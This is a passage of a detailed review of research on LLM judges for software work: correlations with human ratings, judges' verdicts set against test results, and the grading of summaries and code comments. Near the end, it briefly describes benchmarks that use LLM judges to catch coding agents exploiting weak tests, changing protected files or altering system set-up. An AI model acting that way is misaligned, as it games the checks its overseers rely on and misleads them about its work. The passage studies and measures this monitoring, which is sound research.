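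The data support using large models that write verdicts. Wang and colleagues state one of their findings in almost the same words, but they also call embedding-based and probability-based methods "impractical" for software tasks. They have a good practical reason, since closed models don't provide the numbers these methods need. But their correlations can't show how well the methods would work with a model as strong as GPT-4o.

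A fairer test would keep the model fixed and change only how the score is read from it. Ribeiro and Devanbu (2025), in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, did something close to this with four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each model had to pick the one correct program out of four, using one of three kinds of score:

- the average log-probability of the program
- the model's stated confidence that the program is correct, calculated from the probabilities of fixed replies such as "Very high" or "True"
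- a score from the model's hidden states, the vectors it computes while processing the program

The hidden-state method needs training examples, each with a correct and an incorrect program for the same task. It takes the difference between the hidden states for the two programs in each example, then finds the main direction in which these differences vary. A new program scores highly if its hidden state points in that direction.

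On BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks that use common software libraries, choosing a program at random was correct 27.5% of the time. Choosing by log-probability was correct only 5% to 6% of the time, and choosing by stated confidence was correct 24% to 41% of the time. Choosing by hidden states was correct 50% to 56% of the time when the training examples came from BigCodeBench, and 26% to 48% when they came from an easier benchmark.

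Log-probability probably did so badly because of the set-up. The correct program was always the benchmark's own solution, while the wrong ones came from language models such as GPT-4o, and models tend to assign higher probability to model-written code. The hidden-state method might have exploited the same difference in origin, but it also worked in a test where a single model wrote all the programs being ranked. In that test, it raised the success rate on HumanEval, an easier benchmark, by 21.3% on average, compared with 17.7% for the best existing ranking method.

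The signal is also fragile. In *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) tried 576 combinations of model, prompt, data and way of calculating the direction, and none was best throughout. They also trained the method on pairs of programs that differed only in the bug. This should have removed distractions such as variable names and coding style, but it did not improve the results.

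Outside software, *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained simple classifiers on the hidden states of models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The classifiers graded answers to maths and science questions much better than the same models did when prompted for a verdict. But the target scores came from DeepSeek-V3, so the experiment measured agreement with a larger model rather than with people.

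Asking a small model for a written verdict is probably not the best way to get a grade from it. Researchers would need access to a closed frontier model's hidden states to run the same experiment on it.

### How certain the lead over conventional metrics is

Wang and colleagues report whether each correlation differs from zero. They don't test whether one grader's correlation is higher than another's, or give any margins of error. The Fisher transformation provides an approximate margin for a correlation r based on n answers:

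z = ½ × ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

95% interval for z = z ± 1.96 / √(n − 3)

For DeepSeek-V2.5 on generation, r is 0.6851 and n is 150, so z is 0.839, with an interval from 0.677 to 1.000. Converting back to r and multiplying by 100 gives an interval of about 59 to 76 for the correlation of 68.51. METEOR's correlation of 65.55 is well inside that interval, and its own interval is about 55 to 74.

Overlapping intervals aren't enough to determine whether one grader is better than the other, because both scored the same answers and their errors may be related. Williams's test accounts for this. *David vs. Goliath* (2025), a study of generated code for driving scenarios, used it to show that one text-similarity measure correlated more strongly with expert ratings than BLEU did.

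Williams's test also requires the correlation between the two graders, DeepSeek-V2.5 and METEOR. Wang and colleagues don't report it, but on this task the highest Spearman correlation between any conventional metric and any judge without special training was 47.25. With that value, the test gives a t of about 0.5, and significance at the usual 5% level requires about 2. Detecting a real lead of three points would take roughly 2,000 answers.

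The true uncertainty is probably even greater. The 150 answers come in groups of three that share an instruction, so they contain less information than 150 unrelated answers would. DeepSeek-V2.5 was also the best of several judges, and the best result in a group tends to be partly due to luck.

The translation result still holds, since GPT-4o's interval of about 72 to 84 doesn't overlap ChrF++'s, which is about 19 to 48. ROUGE-L's lead over the best judge on summarization is also statistically significant under Williams's test, but only narrowly.

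DeepSeek-V2.5's tie with METEOR on code generation is more impressive because the model had no reference answer. It judged each answer from the description, while METEOR compared the answer with the function the project's developers had written. METEOR can't produce a score without a reference, so DeepSeek-V2.5 is the only usable option of the two when none exists. When one does exist, a team could give it to the judge too, but Wang and colleagues didn't test that.

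### How close to human the judges came

Wang and colleagues call the best results near-human because 81.32 on translation and 68.51 on generation are not far below the 85.86 and 79.70 between the two human raters. But the human figures compare one rater with the other, while the judge's figures compare it with the average of both, which is less noisy and so easier to match.

A better comparison is with a hypothetical third rater who agrees with each of the two as well as they agree with each other. If c is the correlation between any two of these people, and their scores are equally spread out, the third rater's correlation with the average of the other two is

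c / √[(1 + c) / 2]

This gives about 89 for translation, 84 for generation and 79 for summarization. The best judges score 8, 16 and 53 points short of these figures. The top of BatchEval's interval on translation, about 86, is also below 89. "Near-human" is still a fair description of the translation result, but it is generous for the generation result.

The two headline figures also come from different judges, 81.32 from BatchEval with GPT-4o and 68.51 from DeepSeek-V2.5. A team has to choose a judge before it knows the results. It would have got 79 and 57 with plain GPT-4o, or 70 and 69 with DeepSeek-V2.5.

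The answers themselves probably flattered the judges as well. Some came from a model with 1.3 billion parameters and others from one 26 times as large, so their quality presumably varied a lot, and large differences are easier to detect. Suppose a judge has a correlation of 0.79 and the spread of human scores then shrinks by half, while the judge's errors stay the same size. With u for the new spread as a fraction of the old, the correlation becomes

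r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²) = 0.54

Something similar could happen when all the answers come from strong models. None of the answers in the study came from a frontier model, so the study can't show how well a judge grades work by a model as capable as itself.

### From tracking scores to doing the job

A judge that matched a third rater's correlation could still be too lenient. Wang and colleagues don't report how often their judges would have accepted work that people rejected, which is what matters to anyone using a judge to decide what to merge. The same judges were also poor at comparing two answers. Their best accuracy on any task was about 65%, and their choices often changed when the answers swapped places.

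Szych and Schwerk call the study's findings highly important but see no proof that judges can safely replace people, partly because accuracy varied so much between tasks. *Bias in the Loop* cites the study as a reason to doubt that judges can simply replace human evaluators. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2025), which covers 20 language tasks outside software, also reports large variation and recommends checking a judge against human judgments before using it.

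The study makes a good case for using GPT-4o as an extra rater of translations written by small models. For code generation, it found that a judge can roughly match METEOR without a reference answer, which is useful but not nearly enough to replace a person.

### Later comparisons with newer models

No published study appears to have repeated the full comparison of the three families on these tasks with models from 2025 or 2026, though several cover part of it.

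Katzy, Huang and colleagues come closest in *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026). They had people label the errors in 12,500 code comments that models wrote in English, Dutch, Greek, Polish and Chinese. They then tested conventional metrics, BERTScore, LLM judges and BARTScore, which is based on probabilities from the BART model.

Katzy and colleagues also replaced the models inside BERTScore and BARTScore with newer ones, including some specialised for code or particular languages. These methods still often failed to distinguish correct comments from wrong ones or even from random noise. LLM judges agreed most closely with people, but they were too critical and missed important errors of language and meaning.

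This makes it less likely that the embedding and probability methods did poorly in 2024 only because the models were old. But the comparison still can't fully separate the effect of the model from that of the method, because it didn't test all three methods with the same frontier model.

*Beyond Text Matching* (2026) leaves out probability-based methods but tests newer judges. It covers reverse engineering, which means working out what a compiled program does without its source code. Three experts scored 411 model outputs for each of three tasks: naming a function, summarising it, and making the code recovered from the compiled program easier to read. The table shows some of the Pearson correlations with the experts' scores, again multiplied by 100. Sentence-BERT is an embedding-based method that compares whole sentences.

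| Grader | Function names | Summaries | Readable code |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChrF++ | 65.24 | 46.64 | 40.60 |
| Sentence-BERT | 65.54 | 56.66 | 38.19 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 55.23 | 65.77 | 50.20 |
| GPT-4o | 69.57 | 75.43 | 57.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.93 | 77.90 | 60.94 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 74.28 | 76.68 | 69.88 |

Phi-4 is slightly smaller than the 16B judge that did badly in 2024, yet it beat both similarity measures on two of the three tasks. A judge may therefore not need to be huge if it is newer and better. DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o wrote some of the answers they graded, which might have raised or lowered their results.

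GPT-4o's results on summaries are the most surprising, at 75.43 here and 23.15 in the study by Wang and colleagues. The two teams used versions of GPT-4o released only a few months apart, so the difference probably comes from the summaries and the standards for grading them. The reverse-engineering experts followed a guideline that explained how to mark down wordy, line-by-line descriptions. The earlier result does not show that GPT-4o is generally incapable of grading summaries.

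*An LLM-as-Judge Metric for Bridging the Gap with Human Evaluation* compares conventional metrics, embedding-based methods and LLM judges on four datasets with human scores, using GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model from 2024. With a one-line prompt, the judge did worse than the best conventional metric on three of the four datasets. On patches, for example, METEOR had a Kendall's τ of 39.6, compared with 34.7 for the judge. The paper's own method gives the judge the reference answer and combines several prompts, choosing the best combination using ten answers that people have already scored. It did best on all four datasets and scored 77.5 on patches.

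The same paper has a more direct test of replacement, because it compares the judge with individual people instead of their average. This table gives the average Cohen's kappa, times 100:

| Dataset | Between two people | Between the judge and a person |
|---|---|---|
| Short Python answers (CoNaLa) | 25.7 | 24.1 |
| Code for a card game (Card2Code) | 30.5 | 35.1 |
| Patches (APR-Assess) | 60.1 | 66.7 |
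| Code summaries (Summary-Assess) | 15.5 | 4.6 |

The result on patches is good evidence for the judge, although the dataset has only 189 of them. On the two code generation datasets, the judge agreed with people as much as they agreed with each other, but that is a low standard because they hardly agreed. On summaries, people agreed with each other even less, and the judge's agreement with them was lower still.

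*DevBench* (2026) tests a single newer judge and no rival methods. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 450 code completions for relevance and helpfulness, and its scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.81 with the average of three people's scores. The correlation ranged from 0.74 for C# to 0.87 for Python. The judge and the people still disagreed by a large margin on 50 of the 450 completions.

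## Agreeing with people versus being right about correctness

The correlations reported so far mostly measure how well a judge agrees with people, not how well it tells working code from broken code. In *DevBench*, for instance, a completion could score well for relevance and helpfulness and still crash.

*On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, by Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, compares eight judges' verdicts with test results on 2,686 functions. Even the best judge did far worse than Wang and colleagues' correlations with human scores would suggest.

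### GPT-4-turbo against the tests

The functions came from CoderEval, a benchmark of 230 Java and 230 Python problems. Each problem has a description, a working solution and a set of tests. Eight models wrote solutions: three sizes of DeepSeek Coder, three sizes of CodeLlama, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo. The same models then judged these solutions and the human-written ones, a total of 1,405 Java and 1,281 Python functions. They were shown the description, the signature and the function, but no reference answer, because a reviewer wouldn't normally have one.

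Crupi and colleagues first checked the quality of the tests. They dropped 20 Java and 39 Python problems because the benchmark's own solution failed. For nine of the remaining 210 Java problems, a function with an empty body passed. Functions that only returned a fixed value, such as 0 or null, passed for another 17 Java problems and one Python problem. In total, about one in eight of the Java test suites passed a function that had not been implemented.

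Removing those problems left 184 in Java and 190 in Python. Crupi and colleagues later read through the judges' errors and still found a few wrong functions that had passed the remaining tests.

GPT-4-turbo, a leading model in early 2024, was the best judge overall:

| GPT-4-turbo as a judge | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Correct functions accepted | 72% | 46% |
| Wrong functions accepted | 50% | 35% |
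| Youden's J | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.21 | 0.10 |

GPT-4-turbo was stricter in Python than in Java, but no better at telling correct functions from incorrect ones. If a team had a batch of Java functions, half of them correct, and kept only those that GPT-4-turbo accepted, about 59% of the kept functions would be correct, compared with 50% if the team had picked at random. In Python the figure would be 57%.

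Changing the prompt made little difference. Crupi and colleagues tried four prompts, which asked for a verdict alone, a verdict with reasons, step-by-step reasoning before a verdict, or a "slow thinking" procedure from CodeJudge, an earlier LLM judge. GPT-4-turbo's kappa stayed between 0.15 and 0.21 in Java and between 0.05 and 0.11 in Python. The table gives the results for step-by-step reasoning.

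*Bias in the Loop* slightly overstates the study's findings when it cites them as evidence that large proprietary models are consistently the most reliable judges. When the prompt asked only for a verdict, CodeLlama 34B had a kappa of 0.21 in Java, while GPT-4-turbo had 0.16. Even the most reliable of the eight judges was not very reliable.

### What the judges got wrong

To find the causes, Crupi and colleagues read 15 false acceptances and 15 false rejections by each model. In 37% of the false acceptances, the judge overlooked a bug, such as a missing check for null values that the description explicitly asked for. In 32%, it lacked the information that the function had to use particular objects or other code from the surrounding project. In 27%, the description was ambiguous, so a careful human reader might have made the same mistake.

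Missing context cannot be the main reason for the judges' poor results, because they did no better on the 80 Java and 58 Python problems that didn't depend on outside code.

Invented faults were the most common cause of false rejections, accounting for 33%. Judges criticised statements that weren't in the function or wrongly listed features as missing. Another 19% came from misunderstanding the code. Some judges also rejected working functions for being inefficient, though they weren't asked about efficiency. These percentages pool all eight models, including some that were barely better than guessing, so they may not describe GPT-4-turbo's errors very well.

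The judges also seemed to underrate code written by people. Crupi and colleagues measured this with a bias score:

bias = share of functions the judge accepts − share that pass the tests

GPT-4-turbo's bias on Java ranged from +0.19 to +0.35 for functions by the other seven models and was −0.47 for human-written functions. Crupi and colleagues suggest that human code looks less natural to a language model.

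The comparison is lopsided, though, because the researchers had removed every human-written function that failed its tests. The bias for human code therefore can't be above 0, and −0.47 just means that GPT-4-turbo rejected 47% of these working functions.

GPT-4-turbo rejected 28% of all the correct Java functions. The published figures imply that it rejected roughly 20% of the correct ones written by models, which is still a lot. The lower rate for model-written functions could come from the problems rather than from who wrote the solutions, because the human solutions cover all 184 Java problems, while correct model-written solutions exist only for problems that at least one of these models could solve. Comparing human and model solutions to the same problems would be a fairer test.

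There was little sign of self-preference. GPT-4-turbo had its highest bias, +0.41, on its own Java functions, but the effect was negligible, and the other competent judges showed no such preference. Even this small effect may not be favouritism, because a model that misreads a description when writing a function may misread it the same way when judging the result.

### Planted bugs and harmless rewrites

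A judge can accept a correct function without understanding it. To test for this, Crupi and colleagues took 236 Java and 96 Python functions that were correct and that both GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo had accepted. They made two new versions of each. In one, a mutation tool (a program that makes small changes to code) planted a bug at random. The other behaved the same as the original but was written slightly differently, for example with a "while" loop instead of a "for" loop, or with a renamed variable. A judge that understands the function should reject the buggy version and still accept the rewritten one.

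GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo both rejected at least 88% of the buggy versions, and GPT-4-turbo rejected 97% of those in Python. But GPT-4-turbo also changed its verdict on 21% of the harmless rewrites in Java and 36% in Python. GPT-3.5-turbo did so on 46% and 54%. Its high rejection rate for buggy code is much less impressive given that it also rejected about half of the correct code.

GPT-4-turbo's results show that it can detect bugs, yet it accepted half of the wrong Java functions in the main experiment. The kind of bug probably matters. A mutation tool damages one spot in a function that otherwise makes sense, so the damage tends to stand out. A wrong function written by a model often comes from a misreading of the task, and its lines may all be consistent with that misreading, leaving no single line that stands out.

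The mutation test used only functions that both judges had already assessed correctly, which were probably the easier ones. The judges had accepted each function once, so some of the later rejections could be ordinary variation between runs rather than a reaction to the rewrite.

### How a judge can rank well and still fail at the pass mark

Wang and colleagues found correlations of up to 0.81 between LLM judges' scores and people's. Crupi and colleagues found a kappa of at most 0.21 between LLM judges' verdicts and test results. The two studies used different tasks and models, but both results could hold even on the same ones, because a judge can agree with people and still disagree with tests.

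In a hypothetical set of ten answers to a programming problem, four are hopeless, three are nearly right, and three work. The nearly right answers each contain a small mistake, so people give them 4 out of 5, but they fail the tests.

| Answer | Human score | Judge's score | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | Fail |
| B | 1 | 2 | Fail |
| C | 2 | 1 | Fail |
| D | 2 | 2 | Fail |
| E | 4 | 5 | Fail |
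| F | 4 | 4 | Fail |
| G | 4 | 5 | Fail |
| H | 5 | 4 | Pass |
| I | 5 | 5 | Pass |
| J | 5 | 3 | Pass |

The Pearson correlation between the judge and the people is 0.81. Now suppose a team accepts every answer that the judge scores at 4 or more. It accepts E, F, G, H and I, which is two of the three working answers and three of the seven broken ones:

Youden's J = 2/3 − 3/7 = 0.24

Cohen's kappa is 0.20, so a judge with the best correlation in Wang and colleagues' study could have roughly the same kappa as GPT-4-turbo had in Java.

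The high correlation comes from the four hopeless answers, which the judge and the people both score far below the rest. Among the other six, the correlation is −0.45. Lowering the pass mark to 3 would make the judge accept the third working answer and raise J to 0.57, but it would still accept all three answers that have a small mistake. Any pass mark high enough to reject those three would reject every answer.

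A small mistake lowers an answer's score by one point on a five-point scale, but it makes the answer fail a test. Many of the answers in Wang and colleagues' study were probably easy to tell apart, but a team that uses a good coding model will mostly see answers like the last six.

### What newer models have changed

The best models of 2026 are much better at this. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 900 C++ programs for *Beyond the Verdict*, covering 39 problems from the USACO 2026 programming contests. Five models and five people wrote the programs, a third of which were correct. The judges saw only the problem and the program. The contests' official tests served as the reference standard.

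Deng and colleagues report precision (the share of accepted programs that were correct) and recall (the share of correct programs that were accepted). The approximate rates below follow from those figures and the fact that one third of the programs were correct.

| Judge | Problems | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Easier | 97% | 7% | 0.90 |
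| GPT-5.5 | Harder | 80% | 4% | 0.77 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Easier | 94% | 4% | 0.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Harder | 68% | 3% | 0.65 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Harder | 50% | 25% | 0.26 |

GPT-5.5's overall accuracy was 94.4% on the easier problems and 90.8% on the harder ones. Claude Opus 4.8's was 94.8% and 82.4%. Claude's 82.4% is lower than the rates in the table imply, probably because some of its replies contained no usable verdict.

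When a judge rejected a program, it also had to write code that generates an input on which the program fails. A separate system then ran the program on that input. GPT-5.5 produced a valid failing input for 92% of the wrong programs on harder problems, without running anything itself. This is stronger evidence of understanding than the mutation test provides, because a lucky guess or a vague suspicion would not produce an input that breaks the program.

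Deng and colleagues also used 1,046 faulty programs from another contest site. Each had passed the site's standard tests before another user found an input that broke it. GPT-5.5 rejected 90% of the programs and Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 76%. If the standard tests had defined correctness, these correct rejections would have counted as errors.

Most of the improvement since GPT-4-turbo, from a J of 0.22 to one of 0.77, is probably real, but the difference in scores slightly exaggerates it. Contest problems state every rule and the limits on every input, and the programs don't depend on a larger project, which removes two of the main causes of false acceptance in CoderEval. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had also written some of the programs they judged. Still, the result for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from 2025, shows that contest problems are not easy to judge.

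Not every recent model does this well. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation* (Amin, Watanobe and colleagues, 2026) had four models estimate the probability that each of 517 contest submissions would be accepted. Of these, 158 had passed. The models also received parts of the participants' conversations with AI tools, where available. The measure was ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct program gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. DeepSeek V4 Flash reached 0.92, GPT-5.2 0.82, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.77 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 0.70.

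The ranking may partly reflect how long each model worked on its answer. DeepSeek V4 Flash took about 80 seconds per program, while GPT-5.2 took less than two seconds. Giving the judges the full problem statement raised ROC-AUC by 0.13 to 0.30 compared with an earlier run, in which Amin and colleagues gave them only the problem's identifier.

ROC-AUC measures ranking, and the problem with pass marks in the ten-answer example also appears in real data. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 181 programs a probability of exactly 1 of being correct, which is more than the total number that passed. When Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a probability above 0.85, only 40% to 50% of the programs were correct.

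It was also hard to find a cut-off that worked on new programs. When GPT-5.2 judged without seeing the participants' conversations, its score on a measure of pass/fail accuracy fell by 62.5% if Amin and colleagues set the cut-off on one group of submissions and applied it to another. A team turning a judge's probabilities into verdicts should choose its cut-off on programs with known results, then check it on different ones.

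Amin and colleagues also ran a newer version of the mutation test. They planted single bugs in accepted programs and compared their effect with that of harmless edits, such as adding a comment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered its estimate by more than 0.05 for only one of 129 harmless edits (0.8%), and DeepSeek V4 Flash for 27 of 180 (15%). Both rates are below GPT-4-turbo's 21% and 36%, but these edits were milder than replacing one kind of loop with another.

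Claude Sonnet 4.5 was better than Gemini 2.5 Pro at telling planted bugs from harmless edits, but no better at predicting which real submissions would pass. GPT-4-turbo's success with planted bugs was a poor guide to its success with natural ones, and the same seems true of these newer models.

*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) tested five models on over 700 short programming tasks, each with a correct and a buggy function, by asking whether the code met the requirement. With a plain yes-or-no prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted only 2% to 7% of the buggy functions, depending on the benchmark, but rejected 26% to 59% of the correct ones. GPT-4o accepted 2% to 11% of the buggy functions and rejected 26% to 36% of the correct ones. Many of the bugs were planted, so the low rates of false acceptance may not carry over to natural mistakes. This doesn't affect the false rejection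 rates, which were measured on correct code.

Some judges became stricter when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a corrected version of the code. GPT-4o's rate of false rejection on HumanEval rose from 26% to 73%, while the rates for Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed much less. Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations that all five models gave for wrong rejections. In almost half, the model claimed that the logic was faulty, often without a checkable example. In another 14%, it relied on a requirement that the task did not contain. Complaints about style or speed were rare.

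The typical error has changed since GPT-4-turbo, which accepted half of the wrong Java functions. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, tested on harder problems, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, tested on short tasks, were all much more likely to reject a correct program than to accept a wrong one.

*Verus-SpecGym* (2026) reports a counterexample from a related task. GPT-5.3-Codex judged formal specifications, which are precise statements of what a program must do that software can check. It accepted 310 of 336 good specifications, but also 49 of 191 bad ones (26%). Its J of 0.67 is close to that of Claude Opus 4.8 on harder contest problems, but its false acceptance rate is much higher. GPT-5.3-Codex had written the specifications itself, so it may have accepted some bad ones because it misread the problem the same way both times.

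## Grading summaries, comments, style and compliance

Tests can't check whether a code summary leaves out something important or whether a function is easy to read, so the realistic alternatives to an LLM judge are a person and a conventional metric. An LLM judge can therefore be useful here even if it is far from perfect.

### Summaries, one quality at a time

The second half of *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* deals with summaries. Crupi and colleagues first considered an existing dataset in which 226 developers had rated summaries of Java code. They rejected it partly because the developers barely agreed (Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.2 for whether the summaries had the right content) and partly because the summaries came from old systems that wrote much worse than modern models.

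They built their own dataset from 99 of the longest Java functions and 99 of the longest Python functions in CoderEval. Each function had the original developer's summary and up to five more, written by three sizes of CodeLlama, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo. This made 1,163 summaries. Nine people with master's degrees in computing shared the rating, with three people scoring each summary from 1 to 5 on three qualities:

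- content adequacy, or how much of the information in the code the summary covers
- conciseness, or how far it avoids unnecessary information
- fluency and understandability, or how easy it is to read

Written guidelines defined each score. For example, a summary that was easy to read but might require some specialist knowledge earned a 4 for fluency and understandability.

The five models then judged the same summaries without a reference answer. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha among the human raters, and between GPT-4-turbo and the median of the three human scores.

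| Quality | People, Java | GPT-4-turbo, Java | People, Python | GPT-4-turbo, Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content adequacy | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Conciseness | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Fluency and understandability | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.44 |

GPT-4-turbo did best on content adequacy, and in Python it agreed with the human raters almost as well as they agreed with each other. This comparison slightly favors the model, because its scores were compared with the median human score rather than with one person's scores. GPT-3.5-turbo reached only 0.18 and 0.17 on content adequacy, and the CodeLlama models showed no real agreement with the human raters.

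The low alphas for conciseness may make GPT-4-turbo look worse than it was. People gave nearly all the Java summaries high marks, with averages between 4.45 and 4.92 for each source. When scores vary this little, chance would produce little disagreement, so a few one-point differences lower alpha a lot. GPT-4-turbo's average conciseness score was within 0.4 points of the human average for every source.

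More elaborate prompts didn't help overall. In Java, step-by-step reasoning raised the alpha for content adequacy from 0.58 to 0.60 but lowered it for conciseness from 0.40 to 0.17. Crupi and colleagues also tried giving the judge the human raters' guidelines, and still found the plain prompt the best compromise.

GPT-4-turbo showed no bias towards its own summaries. It ranked the sources of the Java summaries by content adequacy in almost the same order as people did, swapping only the bottom two. People gave the original developers' summaries, which were in the bottom two, an average of 2.97, compared with 4.68 for GPT-4-turbo's. Conventional metrics often use the developer's comment as the reference answer, so they would give higher scores to summaries that resemble text people consider mediocre.

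Crupi and colleagues call GPT-4-turbo a reliable judge of summary quality. Their claim is reasonable for content adequacy but too strong for the other two qualities.

### Why Wang and colleagues found the opposite

In the study by Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o's scores for summaries had a Pearson correlation of only 0.23 with human scores, and ROUGE-L did better. Comparing this figure with alpha probably understates the gap, because only alpha penalises a judge for scoring everything too high.

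One likely reason is that Wang and colleagues compared overall scores, which combine several qualities. A judge and a person may agree that a summary is complete but too long, yet give it different overall scores because one of them gives length more weight. They would agree if they scored completeness and length separately.

The summaries were different too. Crupi and colleagues used long functions and a mix of weak and strong models, so some summaries covered far more of the code than others. In Java, average content adequacy ranged from 2.88 to 4.68 across sources, and large differences are easier for a judge to detect.

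Favouring long explanations could also have lowered a judge's agreement with people in one study and raised it in the other. Wang and colleagues' raters could see the developer's short comment, so a judge that favoured long explanations, as GPT-4o seemed to, would agree with them less. Crupi and colleagues defined content adequacy as covering everything a reader can infer from the code, which long explanations are more likely to do.

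Neither study applied both sets of criteria to the same summaries, so it isn't clear how much each difference matters. But GPT-4-turbo's good result on content adequacy doesn't show that it can recognise a good docstring, the short description that developers put at the start of a function. A team that wants short docstrings should say so in the judge's instructions.

### Whether agreement between models is a good sign

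Ahmed, Devanbu and colleagues propose using agreement between different models to gauge whether a judge suits a task before a team pays people to check it. They posted their study, *Can LLMs Replace Manual Annotation of Software Engineering Artifacts?*, in August 2024 and revised it in February 2025.

They took ten labelling tasks that people had done for five earlier studies, and gave six models the same instructions plus a few worked examples. The table shows the average alpha between pairs of raters. Of the six models, it includes the three strongest: GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

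| Task | Two people | A person and a model | Two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the summary accurate? | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| Is the summary complete? | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.74 |
| Is the summary concise? | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.74 |
| Are two summaries similar? | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Does a variable's name suit its value? | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Does a requirement describe a cause and effect? | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
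| Do two functions have the same goal? | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Do they perform the same operations? | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Do they have the same effects? | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Did a code change resolve an automated warning? | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.12 |

On seven of the ten tasks, the models agreed with individual people about as well as people agreed with each other, or slightly better.

Ahmed and colleagues then replaced one randomly chosen human rating of each item with GPT-4's and checked whether the overall agreement changed. It did not change significantly on the same seven tasks, so they conclude that a model can safely replace one rater. But the variable-name task had 11 human ratings of each item and only 40 items, so swapping one rating per item could hardly have made a difference. The test also shows only that GPT-4 agrees with the human raters about as well as they agree with each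 other, and the raters could be wrong.

Ahmed and colleagues warn against replacing more than one human rater with a model. The models mostly agreed with each other more than people did, so using several would inflate agreement without improving the labels.

The paper's rule of thumb is that a model can replace one rater if the alpha between strong models is above 0.5. The supporting evidence is a Spearman correlation of 0.65 between model–model agreement and human–model agreement. With only ten tasks, however, the Fisher transformation gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.03 to 0.91. The correlation also falls to about 0.42 without the two tasks that have the lowest model–model agreement.

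Low agreement between models is therefore a useful warning that a task doesn't suit them, but high agreement is weaker evidence that it does. On conciseness, the models had an alpha of 0.74 with each other and only 0.21 with people. The models seem to share a standard of conciseness that people don't share, although people hardly agreed among themselves either.

For tasks that fail the test, Ahmed and colleagues suggest using the model only where it is most confident, as measured by the probability it assigns to its answer. With this method, GPT-4 could replace one rating on half of the warnings and 60% of the requirements without significantly changing overall agreement. Many newer closed models don't provide these probabilities, so the method is harder to use now.

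### Comments in five languages

Katzy and colleagues cite this result, but they concluded from their own tests in 2026 that model judges can't replace people for grading code comments in several languages. Their eight judges included Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, which are newer than GPT-4 but were not the strongest models available.

Katzy and colleagues gave the judges the surrounding code, the original comment and a list of 26 types of error, with instructions in the language of the comment. The judges had to list the errors and label each comment as correct, partially correct or incorrect. Katzy and colleagues then compared these labels with those of native speakers. They used a weighted kappa, which treats a disagreement between "correct" and "partially correct" as less serious than one between "correct" and "incorrect".

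The best judges reached a kappa of 0.6 to 0.8 in some languages, but none reached 0.3 in Chinese. The judges may be worse at Chinese, or the human labels may be unusually strict. People labelled about 12% of the Chinese comments as fully correct, compared with 64% of the English ones, and only a few people labelled each language.

In English, the judges were too harsh. When the judges labelled a comment correct, people nearly always considered it at least partially correct, but people also accepted many of the comments the judges labelled incorrect. In the other languages, the judges were more likely to pass comments that people considered wrong. Anyone using these judges to compare languages would therefore underestimate how much worse the comment-writing models are outside English.

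The judges were fairly good at spotting concrete errors, such as comments containing runnable code, web addresses or personal information, but they flagged missing details much more often than people did.

Some judges also failed to give usable answers. With a step-by-step prompt, Qwen3-VL-235B returned empty verdicts for more than 60% of Polish prompts and more than 80% of Dutch ones. The problem disappeared with a different prompt, so teams have to test the exact combination of model, prompt and language they plan to use.

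Conventional metrics had one advantage over embedding-based ones. They gave most random text a score close to 0, so they can at least serve as a quick check for gibberish.

### Narrow checks and open ones

Judges can also check whether work follows rules that tests don't cover. *ProjDevBench* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had AI coding agents build or complete 20 software projects. Tests determined 80% of each agent's score, and a code review determined the rest. The review looked for violations such as using a banned library, changing a protected file or exploiting weak tests. Scripts caught the obvious violations, and an LLM judge looked for the subtler ones.

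Lu and colleagues compared the judge's yes-or-no verdicts with the majority vote of several people. The judge was 85.2% accurate, with a kappa of 0.71. These figures imply a chance agreement of about 0.49, so violations and non-violations must have been about equally common, and the judge could not have reached that accuracy by always giving the same verdict.

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used judges to check whether coding agents did things they shouldn't have while working on a task. Three people labelled 200 runs, and the table shows how often each judge agreed with the majority label.

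| Check | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the agent read the right files? | 96.5% | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| Did it leave the system's set-up alone? | 92.5% | 98.0% | 74.0% |
| Did it avoid wasting computing resources? | 93.5% | 98.0% | 48.0% |
| Did it do what the task required? | 72.0% | 68.5% | 70.5% |

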